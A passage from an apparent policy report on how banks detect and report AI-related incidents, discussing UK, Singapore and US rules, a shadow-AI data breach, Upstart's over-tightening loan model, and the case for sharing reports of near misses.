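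The UK rules leave more to judgement. A firm must tell the FCA immediately about a matter that could affect its ability to provide adequate services and could cause serious detriment to a customer. It must also disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told about. Neither duty depends on whether the data or the model was at fault. Nine days of wrongful refusals probably qualify, and a careful compliance officer would notify the FCA the same day. More specific rules on operational incidents start on 18 March 2027. They focus on disrupted services and compromised customer data, so a bank with a badly retrained model may still have to use the general duties to decide whether to report.

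Singapore sets the shortest deadline in hours, though the UK's requirement to report "immediately" is stricter. Singapore's technology risk notice for banks, in its current form since May 2024, requires a bank to notify MAS within an hour of discovering a relevant incident and to send an analysis of the cause within 14 days. The notice covers only security breaches and failures of critical systems that have a severe and widespread effect on operations or a material effect on customer service. The lender's model never stopped working, so it is hard to call this a failure under the notice.

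### The thin public record

The best-documented AI incident at a bank in 2025 or 2026 involved customer information entered into an unauthorised AI application, rather than a wrong decision by a model. CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the SEC, states that the company's subsidiary, Community Bank in Pennsylvania, learned of the incident on 5 May. The information included names, dates of birth and social security numbers. The bank's services kept running, but the company judged the incident material on 7 May because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, and filed the report on 11 May.

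*A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) reports that an employee uploaded customer data to an AI application, and that the bank said it contacted the vendor before a model could train on the data. The bank's filing does not name the application or give the number of customers affected.

The company met its deadline comfortably. A listed US company has four business days to disclose a material cybersecurity incident, counted from when it decides the incident is material, not from when it detects it, according to a law firm briefing from WSGR Data Advisor (2026). This company took two days to decide. The rule worked here because the exposure of Social Security numbers is a familiar kind of harm.

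An episode at Upstart, a US company whose AI scores loans for banks, credit unions and investors, is much harder to classify. Upstart said in its *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) that in the third quarter of 2025 its model reacted to economic signals by approving fewer people and raising interest rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Upstart made about 428,000 loans that quarter and would have made roughly 69,000 more at the earlier rate.

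The chief executive, Dave Girouard, told investors that the system was "behaving exactly as it was designed" and was "maybe overreacting". Both could be true if the design was too sensitive. The chief technology officer, Paul Gu, said the tightening came partly from real volatility in the economy and partly from the model's design and chance variation in its data. He expected recalibrating the model to halve the unwanted monthly swings. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the explanation confusing, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025).

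The model may have been right to avoid some of those 69,000 loans, and higher rates will have put off some applicants. Upstart did not estimate how many people it should have approved, and it did not describe the episode as an incident. Investors heard about it because loan volumes fell short of expectations. If the model had turned away the wrong people while total volume stayed steady, the quarterly figures would not have shown the problem.

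No bank has published a comparable account of a wrong model decision in these two years, from detection through to compensation. That is weak evidence that such incidents are rare. If there had been 20 serious incidents, each with a 5% chance of becoming public in any detail, there would be a 36% chance of hearing about none of them. Without such accounts, much of the advice on handling AI incidents, including the invented timeline above, relies on reasoning and on older failures of ordinary software.

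### Should banks report more?

People who favour wider reporting argue that banks share suppliers and therefore share faults. Suppose nine other lenders of the same size use the same bureau, and each is wrongly declining 21 people a working day. If a warning from the first lender let each of them fix the fault five working days sooner, it would spare 945 people a wrongful refusal. Reports of near misses are useful for the same reason. A lender that catches the changed field in a test has harmed nobody, but its competitors urgently need to know about the change.

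Banks could also compare cases of a new kind of event before they understand it. In October, *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) reported on outside agents operating in customers' accounts. If a customer has given an agent their password, no system at the bank has failed, and a single bank may see too few cases to learn which agents are dangerous.

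Opponents of reporting near misses worry mainly about volume. If a report takes six hours to prepare and a bank has 20 near misses a month, the work takes 120 hours, or most of one employee's time. If 300 banks did the same, the supervisor would receive 6,000 reports a month and might overlook the important ones. According to the summary of ESMA's report, European supervisors adjusted the thresholds for clients and counterparties when they wrote the DORA rules, to reduce the reporting burden.

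Confidentiality is a harder objection. A description of how an agent got past a control helps criminals as well as other banks. Customers' lawyers may ask for the report, so the bank's lawyers will want to remove anything that sounds like an admission, which is often the part other banks could learn from. A bank that expects punishment may also stop looking for near misses.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US pilots and other aviation staff. It removes identifying details before it shares a report, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. Banking could also have one body collect reports and another impose fines. Anonymity would be harder to achieve, because a report about an unusual lending model may identify the bank even without naming it.

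Existing information-sharing arrangements mostly cover security. The FSB's June draft recommends sharing relevant information with key stakeholders, but only as part of managing cyber and ICT risks. DORA lets banks voluntarily notify supervisors of significant cyber threats, but has no equivalent channel for near misses such as a model error caught just before it led the bank to refuse the wrong people.

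The strongest case is for a short, fast warning about faults in shared data and models, separate from any full investigation. A warning such as "The income field is now weekly for some applicants; check the new field beside it" reveals no customer's data and little about the lender's model, and would take perhaps half an hour to write. But the lender that sends it does the work and faces the embarrassment while its competitors benefit, so a voluntary scheme may receive few such warnings. A supervisor could instead require the bureau to send the warning, since the bureau knows which lenders use the field.
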